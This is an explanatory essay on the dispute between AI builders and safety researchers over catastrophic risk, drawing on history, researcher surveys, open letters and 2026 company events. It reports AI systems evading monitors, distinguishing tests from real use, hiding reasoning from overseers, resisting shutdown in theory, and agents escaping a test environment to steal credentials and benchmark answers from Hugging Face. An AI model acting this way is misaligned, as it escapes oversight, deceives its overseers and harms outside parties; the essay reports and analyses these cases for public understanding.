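# Why some people who build AI discount safety concerns, and how the dispute has been framed

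## What do builders and safety researchers disagree about?

The people who make artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is. Some think that more capable systems could kill enormous numbers of people or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Others think such warnings are naive, or at least badly exaggerated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, traces the worry back to founding figures of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. The latest round of the dispute began in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that Coxon, who had previously worked at Anthropic's rival OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling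 with our lives".

A builder's job is to train, engineer, deploy or operate AI systems, in a company or a university. A safety researcher mainly studies or tries to reduce the risk that AI systems cause serious harm. Many people are both. For example, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable models in the world. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

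The heads of companies that train frontier AI models have also given warnings, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes several of them in support of its proposal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10–25%. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human thinking, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". So "builders against safety researchers" is shorthand for two tendencies, and some people have both.

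### The danger in question

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, including extinction. Few people in the dispute use the term so strictly. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. They also distinguish two routes to disaster. In one, people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for instance by using it to design a pathogen. In the other, which gets more attention in the literature, the AI system pursues goals that clash with human interests.

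That second route starts with misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Developers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and training can teach it the wrong lesson. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

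A wrong goal in a video game is harmless. The argument that one could lead to catastrophe usually relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a capable system the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. For example, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched it off. If the claim holds, a system with a mistaken goal would resist when people noticed the mistake and tried to correct it or switch it off, and it would succeed if it were far more capable than they are. Philosophers still argue about this reasoning. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading versions of the off-switch argument strengthen the case for catastrophe, and concludes that a clearer view of the problem may weaken some of the traditional reasoning.

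### Five meanings of "overstated"

A builder who calls the warnings overstated may mean that disaster is less likely, further off, or milder than claimed, that people can fix the problem as it appears, or that other problems matter more. A person can hold any one of these five views and reject the others, and different evidence bears on each.

Builders and safety researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for it: AI systems must become capable of undermining human control, they must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Someone who gives each condition a probability of one half, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets an overall probability of 12.5%. Someone who gives each condition one in five gets 0.8%. Moderate differences on each condition thus lead to estimates about fifteen-fold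 apart. There are no past cases to count, so the evidence has to come from studying the conditions separately. Experiments can show whether trained systems acquire unintended aims, whether they act on them when they have the chance, and how often monitoring catches them.

It is easier to study whether the danger is *further off*, because there is a record of how AI capabilities have progressed. Opinions vary widely. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper about the role of a leading AI conference, cites experts who expect AI to replace human labour entirely by 2027 and others who regard it as important but "normal" technology. Recent evidence favours those who expected fast progress. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December the strongest models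 often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. But a later date would make the danger less urgent, not smaller, so someone who expects dangerous systems in 2070 may agree with the warnings about everything except the date.

The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus argues mainly that the outcome would be milder than human extinction. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) grants that superintelligent machines will presumably exist one day, but says no one has explained how they would get from a motive and great intelligence to killing every last human. Much of the evidence on that point lies outside computer science, in how pathogens spread, how wars go, how long power grids run without people, and whether remote populations would survive. Even if Marcus is right, his argument would not rule out a catastrophe such as a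 disaster that killed one person in ten.

Engineers may find it most natural to assume that people will fix problems with AI as they appear, since that is how engineers deal with most faults. Swoboda and colleagues call a version of this view the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the case at length on the Lex Fridman podcast, in an interview that Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analyse in *Why They Disagree*. LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually and that every technological breakthrough in history has led to countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, in effect replied on a later episode that people can recover from a cyberattack and patch the hole, but would have no second chance after extinction.

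This claim depends on whether faults show up early, while they are still small, and whether repairs hold. The evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that penalising models for evading oversight can lead them to evade the monitor instead. Both problems make checkpoints less reliable. But researchers found these faults by testing, before they had done great damage, which is roughly what LeCun's argument predicts.

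Finally, a person may think that *other problems matter more*. Franzen, a technology journalist, worries less about AI killing humanity than about some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. Researchers could measure how much harm AI does now and how much of it a given sum of money would prevent. But the ranking also depends on how a person weighs a small chance of an immense loss against smaller, certain losses, which experiments can't settle.

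*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) classified sceptical arguments differently, under the headings of priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Because these headings group objections by topic, two people under the same heading may need quite different evidence to change their minds.

Koçak and colleagues give some indication of which claims the two sides disagree about. They took conclusions about existential risk from guests on the podcast, paired each optimistic one with each pessimistic one, and used language models to find the premises on which the arguments diverged. In 82% of 9,182 pairs, the conclusions directly contradicted each other. About 40% of the underlying disagreements concerned causes, such as whether many good AI systems would keep a bad one in check, and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 19% concerned present facts and 11% values. LeCun and Yampolskiy,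 for example, agree about the current state of the technology and agree that extinction is unacceptable. This is mildly encouraging, because research can narrow disputes about causes and time can settle forecasts. But the podcast favours scientific and technological topics, and people whose main complaint is about priorities may seldom appear on it.

### Two engineers with the same number

Two people can give the same precise estimate of AI risk and still disagree about whether the warnings are overstated. Suppose two engineers, Kim and Lee, do the same job, read the same papers, and both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 5% was the median answer when a 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

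Kim puts the risk of disaster at 5% and says the warnings are overstated, because the newspapers Kim reads treat disaster as certain. Lee says the warnings are understated, because nobody in aviation would accept a 5% risk. If each flight had a 5% chance of crashing, at least one of 14 flights would more likely than not crash (1 − 0.95^14 is about 0.51). If the catastrophe is extinction, a 5% risk to eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

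Suppose Kim and Lee disagree about whether the warnings are overstated but give the same probability of harm. Kim is comparing that probability with press coverage, and Lee is comparing it with a standard of acceptable risk, so no discovery about AI would settle their disagreement. Each could accept the other's point without changing any belief about the technology.

They could still disagree about the comparison. Aviation's figures rest on a long record of flights and crashes, while the 5% for AI is a one-off judgement. Kim might fairly ask whether it deserves the same weight. Lee might answer that nobody would board an aeroplane even if its engineers' 5% figure were only a guess.

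### Critics who belong to neither side

A third group considers extinction far-fetched but still thinks AI is a serious danger. It includes Marcus, the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, and the linguist Emily Bender. They reject the most dramatic warnings, often more harshly than builders do, but they do not conclude that the companies deserve more trust.

*The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) states the position clearly. Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who attends conferences on AI risk as a skeptic, describes the people there as well-meaning experts. Salvaggio worries about bias in automated decisions and the power of the companies, but most of all about misplaced faith. Officials and firms may hand authority to brittle systems because they keep hearing that superhuman machines are a few years away. This concern has held up better than the paper's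 description of the machine as "hopelessly stupid", which has aged badly, because people can trust a capable system too much as easily as a poor one.

These critics also question who counts as an expert. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that reporters in September 2026 assumed that the people making the technology must know best. Marcus accepts that staff at the companies sincerely fear extinction, but doubts that they know much about how the world works outside their technical field. That objection applies equally to builders who are confident about AI. Some of these critics add that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but showing that it has this effect would require separate evidence.

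### Safety researchers against each other

People who take catastrophe seriously disagree about how it would happen. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted for FAR AI, an AI safety research group, between March 2023 and February 2024. The most common account was takeover by a misaligned system, which seven experts accepted to some degree and two explicitly rejected.

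Alex Turner pointed out that language models had not turned out to be literal-minded genies. A user could ask for a short program in a few words and usually get what the user had in mind. Turner thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a human had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of takeover at around 1% and was more afraid of permanent, extreme inequality, which Belrose put at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield described a scenario in which AI systems spread through banking and law without being able to follow social rules, until people stop trusting those institutions and the economy fails. In Daniel Filan's scenario, humans survive in something like a wildlife reserve, with Australia to themselves and no say over anything else.

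They differed over remedies too. Seven stressed regulation and two were unenthusiastic about it. Three thought that campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and one supported a pause. Nine complained that their field relied too heavily on long theoretical arguments, especially those of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who did most to spread the idea of AI takeover. Jamie Bernardi doubted that instrumental convergence was the right thing to fear, because a model might pick up power-seeking from the human writing it was trained on. Hubinger, also among the 17, defended the older theoretical work, saying that researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time.

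McLean's counts are minimums because not every topic came up in every interview. The sample also lacks both ends of the range of views. Everyone in it already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and whose views are among the bleakest. The interviews also predate the far more capable systems of 2026.

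One disagreement they recorded has since grown sharper. Five of the 17 thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although concern for safety had played some part in the founding of each. Coxon, who resigned, wrote in September 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Hubinger, who stayed, agreed that AI could kill everyone and conceded that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, but believed the company was "trying its best".

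## Was this ever a dispute between builders and outsiders?

Coxon's job at both companies was pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. One of the most widely read warnings about AI therefore came from someone who had helped build such systems. People often picture the dispute as one between practical engineers and a group of philosophers, celebrities and activists. That picture partly fits the years from 2014 to 2022, but it fits poorly before and since.

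### Early warnings from inside computing

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the fear of a machine takeover to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might one day hold "supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Turing shared this fear by 1951, when he wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* as a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He began by questioning the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you, and told listeners to expect intelligent machines to "take control" eventually. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and that the process would repeat in an "intelligence explosion".

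In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed an existing IBM program that learned to play checkers from the record of its own games. He reported that it could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener worried that when faster and more capable machines did more important work, people might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished, so that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

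Wiener also worried that machines would follow their instructions too literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making far more bottles than he could sell. A machine trained on war games might win on points under the game's rules at the cost of national survival. People now call this kind of problem misalignment.

Wiener complained that the public dismissed such dangers because it assumed that a machine could produce nothing that people had not put into it. Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, made the same claim in a rebuttal published in *Science* later in 1960, and insisted that machines have no will of their own. So the builder of a learning machine was already telling a theorist that the danger was imaginary. But both men were insiders, and the argument did not spread far. Vold and Harris write that academics gave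 the subject little attention for many years.

### When the best-known warnings came from outsiders

That changed in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine far more intelligent than people might do enormous harm, and that work on the problem should begin long before anyone could build one. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, noted that the book became a bestseller and that Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed it. The same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that superintelligence "could spell the end of the human race". *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?* quotes him in a survey of prominent people's views.

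Many AI researchers saw Musk, Hawking and Gates as famous people talking about somebody else's subject. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that none of the three was an AI researcher and turned instead to people who were, including Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Etzioni thought the popular fear confused intelligence with autonomy, because a system could be very good at solving problems without having any inclination to act for itself.

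Builders and outsiders were never clearly divided on AI safety. Musk helped found OpenAI seven months after that post appeared, partly because he feared what others might build. But the impression that experts were calm and outsiders were frightened was strong enough that Etzioni tried to prove it with a poll.

In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (*MIT Technology Review*, September 2016), Etzioni blamed the alarming headlines largely on Bostrom's influence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had sent an anonymous question on Etzioni's behalf that March to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for long and important contributions to the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically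 every field", and asked when they thought "we" would achieve it.

Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups, described anything over 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

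In their reply, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, mainly pointed out that nobody had asked the fellows whether AI was a threat to humanity. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people to warn about AI as an expert who was not worried.

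In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell argued that a danger can be distant and still serious, as climate change is. They added that Bostrom had never claimed superintelligence was close, and that he thought experts gave too little weight to the chance that it would arrive late. They joked that the same survey answers could have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

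Dafoe and Russell preferred a poll by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. It did ask about consequences, and its respondents included some of the 100 most cited AI researchers. Dafoe and Russell wrote that more than half of those respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This was better evidence because it was at least about harm, but it was still weak. An outcome can be bad on balance without coming close to extinction, and only about three in ten of the people Müller and Bostrom approached answered.

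Etzioni replied in November 2016 that the article had offered "unique data", but he did not explain how a question about dates could measure fear. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Neither side had shown what most AI researchers thought about the risk, but the exchange did show that at least one leading researcher was worried, which readers would not have learned from the original article.

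### The pioneers disagree

In 2023 it became much harder to argue that experts were calm about the risks of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began to warn publicly that AI might escape human control. Bengio, previously unconcerned about existential risk, changed his position the same year. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, remained a vocal sceptic.

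The effect on public debate was quick. *Why Worry?*, the introduction to an issue of Asterisk magazine about AI, says that in January the editors had expected their hardest task to be getting anyone beyond "a small community of professional worriers" to take the subject seriously. Within months, Hinton and Bengio had spoken out and the British prime minister was calling AI an existential risk.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes it in full. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Gates signed it. The heads of the three leading AI companies, Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, also signed, alongside the outsiders of 2015. Dorsey, in *Are AI Experts Worried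 About Its Threat to Humanity?*, describes the wave of headlines about extinction that followed.

A signature on such a short statement is weak evidence of what someone believes. It doesn't commit the signatory to a probability, a date or an action. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign honestly. The statement does rule out the view that the danger is too far-fetched to deserve attention.

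Some builders still held roughly that position. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* with Richards and Lajoie, two academics connected with Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. They made the familiar complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. So the disagreement among the three pioneers also existed within Google, where Hinton had worked, and within Mila.

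In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a stronger statement, which drew support from a wider public. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000 signatories, among them five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and the right. Builders who had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority did not necessarily want a ban.

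### Warnings from company staff in 2026

During 2026 the companies gave their own employees new reasons to worry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several. In April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had found security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. In June it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, and disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems.

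Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two models OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped to the open internet through a vulnerability they found, which had been unknown until then. The models then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to the experiment.

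A week after that disclosure, on 28 July, employees of frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* described this as a request for the ability to brake, and noted that the signatories disagreed among themselves.

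The list of signatories is the best available evidence against the idea that only safety staff worry. A copy saved on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 people: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. They include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and people who train models, run computing infrastructure, write software, sell to customers and recruit staff. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the team's work every month and that a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society".

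The comments also show that people could sign without agreeing on much, so treating all the signatories as equally alarmed would be Etzioni's mistake in the other direction. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, feared that a clumsy attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because planning in advance seemed better than improvising in a crisis. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

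The numbers also don't show how common the worry was at each company. Anthropic accounted for 47% of the signatories, but it has presented itself since its founding as the company most concerned with safety. Google's 191 signatories are a tiny fraction of its workforce, though most Google employees have nothing to do with frontier models. Nobody knows how many people saw the letter and declined to sign.

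Coxon, one of the signatories, resigned six weeks later, on 8 September. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon argued that the companies' safety work could not withstand competitive pressure, though Coxon did not call it fake. Researchers who saw the hazards kept working because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

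Previous resignations over safety had received much less attention. In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) credits the difference to the replies from people still at the companies. Besides Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Critics questioned Coxon's motives and pointed out that Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only that July, but neither point bears on whether the colleagues were telling the truth.

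Within days, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace frontier development. He told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." But Coxon thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Although they shared much of the same fear, Amodei went on building AI and Coxon left the industry.

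By November the argument had extended to what to do with existing models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some of these models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

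Both companies responded without dismissing the danger. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if that hurt the company. Mills's report is good evidence that people inside both companies had serious doubts, but "many employees" could mean dozens or thousands, and readers cannot check the accounts of anonymous sources. Even the unreleased models had not yet far surpassed people in virtually every field, so the fellows in Etzioni's old poll who gave superintelligence no chance of arriving within ten years had been right.

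### Builders who still discount the risk

LeCun is the only member of the trio who remains unworried. In an interview that autumn, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He had left Meta by then to start AMI Labs, a company that works on "world models", systems meant to learn how their surroundings behave and predict what will happen next. He considers large language models, which OpenAI and Anthropic sell, a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

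LeCun is therefore a builder who rejects the method that worries other builders. If language models cannot lead to superintelligence, faster progress with them is less frightening. In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Mathematics and software are large exceptions by now, and they are two of the main skills an AI system would need to help design its successor, the danger the July signatories described.

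LeCun's explanation of the Hugging Face break-in is harder to dismiss. He told Forlini that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and he called such incidents "totally preventable". An OpenAI safety researcher had made much the same complaint about cybersecurity at AI companies, but thought poor security could be one of the main reasons AI caused great harm. The two could agree about why the agents escaped and still disagree about whether companies will fix such faults in time.

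Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at a French national research institute, also saw bad engineering. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he said that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. He called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and said that many of the worried young people at AI companies "aren't really engineers". The July letter counts against that last claim. Its signatories include recruiters and salespeople, but also the head of Anthropic's coding product, pretraining researchers at OpenAI and many software engineers. Coxon was a pretraining researcher too.

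The doubters also include people who build other things, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has founded several robot companies and has long thought the fears exaggerated. Developers who release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do not necessarily think the risk is small, even though a model released this way is almost impossible to recall. Someone who fears a catastrophe could still support open models, for example because closed ones would concentrate power in a few companies. The programmer Willison (2026) describes a letter in favour of open models that appeared shortly before *Pacing the Frontier*. Its supporters appealed to the long tradition of building on other people's software. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but said that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

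### What can be learned from the people who speak

These cases are enough to reject the claim that people who understand AI by building it do not fear it. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are an especially clear example, because they had similar training, worked on the same methods and shared a prize for the results. LeCun's disagreement with the other two can't be due to only one side knowing how neural networks work.

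But the cases can't show whether builders as a group are more or less worried than other people. Those who make public statements differ from those who stay quiet, and a difference in willingness to speak can make public statements a poor guide to what the group thinks. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 engineers are alarmed about AI. If one in five of the alarmed engineers speaks publicly, and only one in a hundred of the others does, the public will hear from 20 alarmed engineers and nine others. About 69% of the engineers who speak will be alarmed, compared with 10% of all the engineers.

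Public statements can also understate how worried builders are, because a frightened engineer may keep quiet to protect a job or a friendship. On the first day's copy of the July letter, 267 of the 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Reporters also choose whom to quote. In 2015 Hawking was more newsworthy than a computer science professor, and in 2026 an Anthropic employee who resigned in alarm was more newsworthy than a contented colleague. Some of the apparent shift from worried outsiders to worried builders may therefore reflect a change in whom the newspapers quoted.

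It is also unclear how many builders changed their minds. Bengio did, but others may have been afraid for years before they said so. Coxon claimed that company executives spoke more fearfully in private than to the press. Others may have joined AI companies because they already feared what AI could become, which could have increased the number of worried builders without anyone becoming more worried.

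## How many AI researchers think the risks are overstated?

Surveys can include people who never sign open letters or talk to reporters. None of the large surveys of AI researchers included a direct question about whether the warnings are overstated. The closest substitute is to compare researchers' own risk estimates with those of the people giving the warnings.

Amodei, for example, estimates the risk of catastrophe at 10–25%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 49% and 62%, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad below 10%. Those researchers seem to think Amodei's range is too high, although his wording covers more kinds of disaster. But the typical answer was 5%, which is too high for someone who thinks the danger is science fiction.

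### Four rounds of the same survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran that survey, the third in a series of four. In each round, the team wrote to people who had published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2022 round covered two machine learning conferences, and the 2023 round added three conferences and a journal. In 2023, the team contacted about 20,000 people, paid respondents $50 each, and got answers from about 15%.

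| Round | Respondents | Answers on extinction or a comparable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Median of 5% on one question |
| 2022 | 738 | Medians of 5%, 5% and 10% on three questions |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10% on four questions |
| 2024 | 1,580 | More than half gave 10% or more |

In 2023, one of the four questions went to every respondent and asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The effects ranged from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad effect. Each respondent also got one of the other three questions, chosen at random. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of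 the human species". Another asked about the same outcome within the next 100 years, and the last asked about it happening because humans could not control advanced AI.

The 2016 survey covered the risks only through a question about AI's long-run effects. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median probability of 5% for "extremely bad" effects and 20% for "extremely good" ones. The team also asked about I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Half of the respondents leaned against the argument for it, giving it at most a 40% chance of being broadly correct, while 29% gave it more than 60%. Anyone who rejects that argument has good reason to think some of the warnings are overstated.

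The newest results also predate the events of 2026. AI Impacts ran the latest round in 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of the respondents put at least a 10% chance on extinction or similar disempowerment, and that 72% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

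Alexander adds that the numbers would probably be higher today. That is plausible, but the earlier rounds give some reason for doubt. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, ChatGPT came out, and the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Yet their median estimates of the chance of extinction did not change.

### How the median can be 5% when half of researchers say 10%

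In 2023, half of the researchers gave extinction or something similar at least a 5% chance when asked one question, and about half gave it at least 10% when asked another. Small differences between the questions look large because people answer in round numbers.

Across the four questions, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%. If 51 of 100 researchers answer 10% or more and 49 answer 5% or less, the median, or middle answer, is 10%. If just two of them switch from 10% to 5%, the median falls to 5%.

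This makes it hard to read a trend into the 2024 result. One of the 2023 questions had already reached 51%, so "over half" is not necessarily the big jump it seems from a median of 5%. Alexander quotes a phrase that all three direct questions share, so the rise since 2023 could be almost nothing or ten percentage points.

The 10% median in 2023 was for the question about humans failing to control AI. The median was lower for the broader question about AI causing extinction in any way, which is odd because the broader outcome must be at least as likely. Different people answered each question, so the inconsistency was only in the group's answers. Even more strangely, respondents expected an even chance of machines beating people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of full automation of every occupation only by 2116.

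AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Grace argues that even rough estimates disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Grace is right, because the claim would be false whether the true median were 5% or 10%. But the estimates are too rough to show that the risk itself is 5%, which is how people who quote the survey often use them.

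### Did worried researchers answer more often?

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, they are only 6% of everyone invited (0.40 × 0.15). In principle, everyone else could think the risk was negligible.

Nobody believes the bias is that extreme, but a much smaller one would matter. In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the results, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested imagining that worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as unworried ones. The 40% in the survey would then correspond to only about 20% of the field (18%, to be exact). Christiano considered that a significant revision. Thousands of AI researchers would still put the chance of disaster at one in ten or higher.

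AI Impacts thinks the bias is small for several reasons. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many can have been safety researchers.

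The team also compared the people who answered with those who didn't. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher estimates of the risk than others. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise the survey's risk estimates.

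The best evidence on this point comes from respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and campaigners can't have produced that figure. But the example given for "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this", and if such people give the same answer as everyone else, it is harder to believe that the answer rests on special knowledge of AI. Researchers who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, which could mean that thinking about it makes people more worried, or that people who were already worried spent more time on it.

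### What does someone mean by 5%?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey's wording, arguing that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea of AI as an existential threat. It also connected the survey with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI. It cited the familiar complaint that focusing on extinction distracts from present harms.

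AI Impacts answers that half of the 2023 respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Grace also says that the project finds funding easily enough to have little reason to please its funders, and that much of the survey's money goes to paying respondents, in order to reduce bias. These are reasonable answers to the charge of steering people, but they don't address the simpler worry that people with no opinion will still give a number when a survey asks for one.

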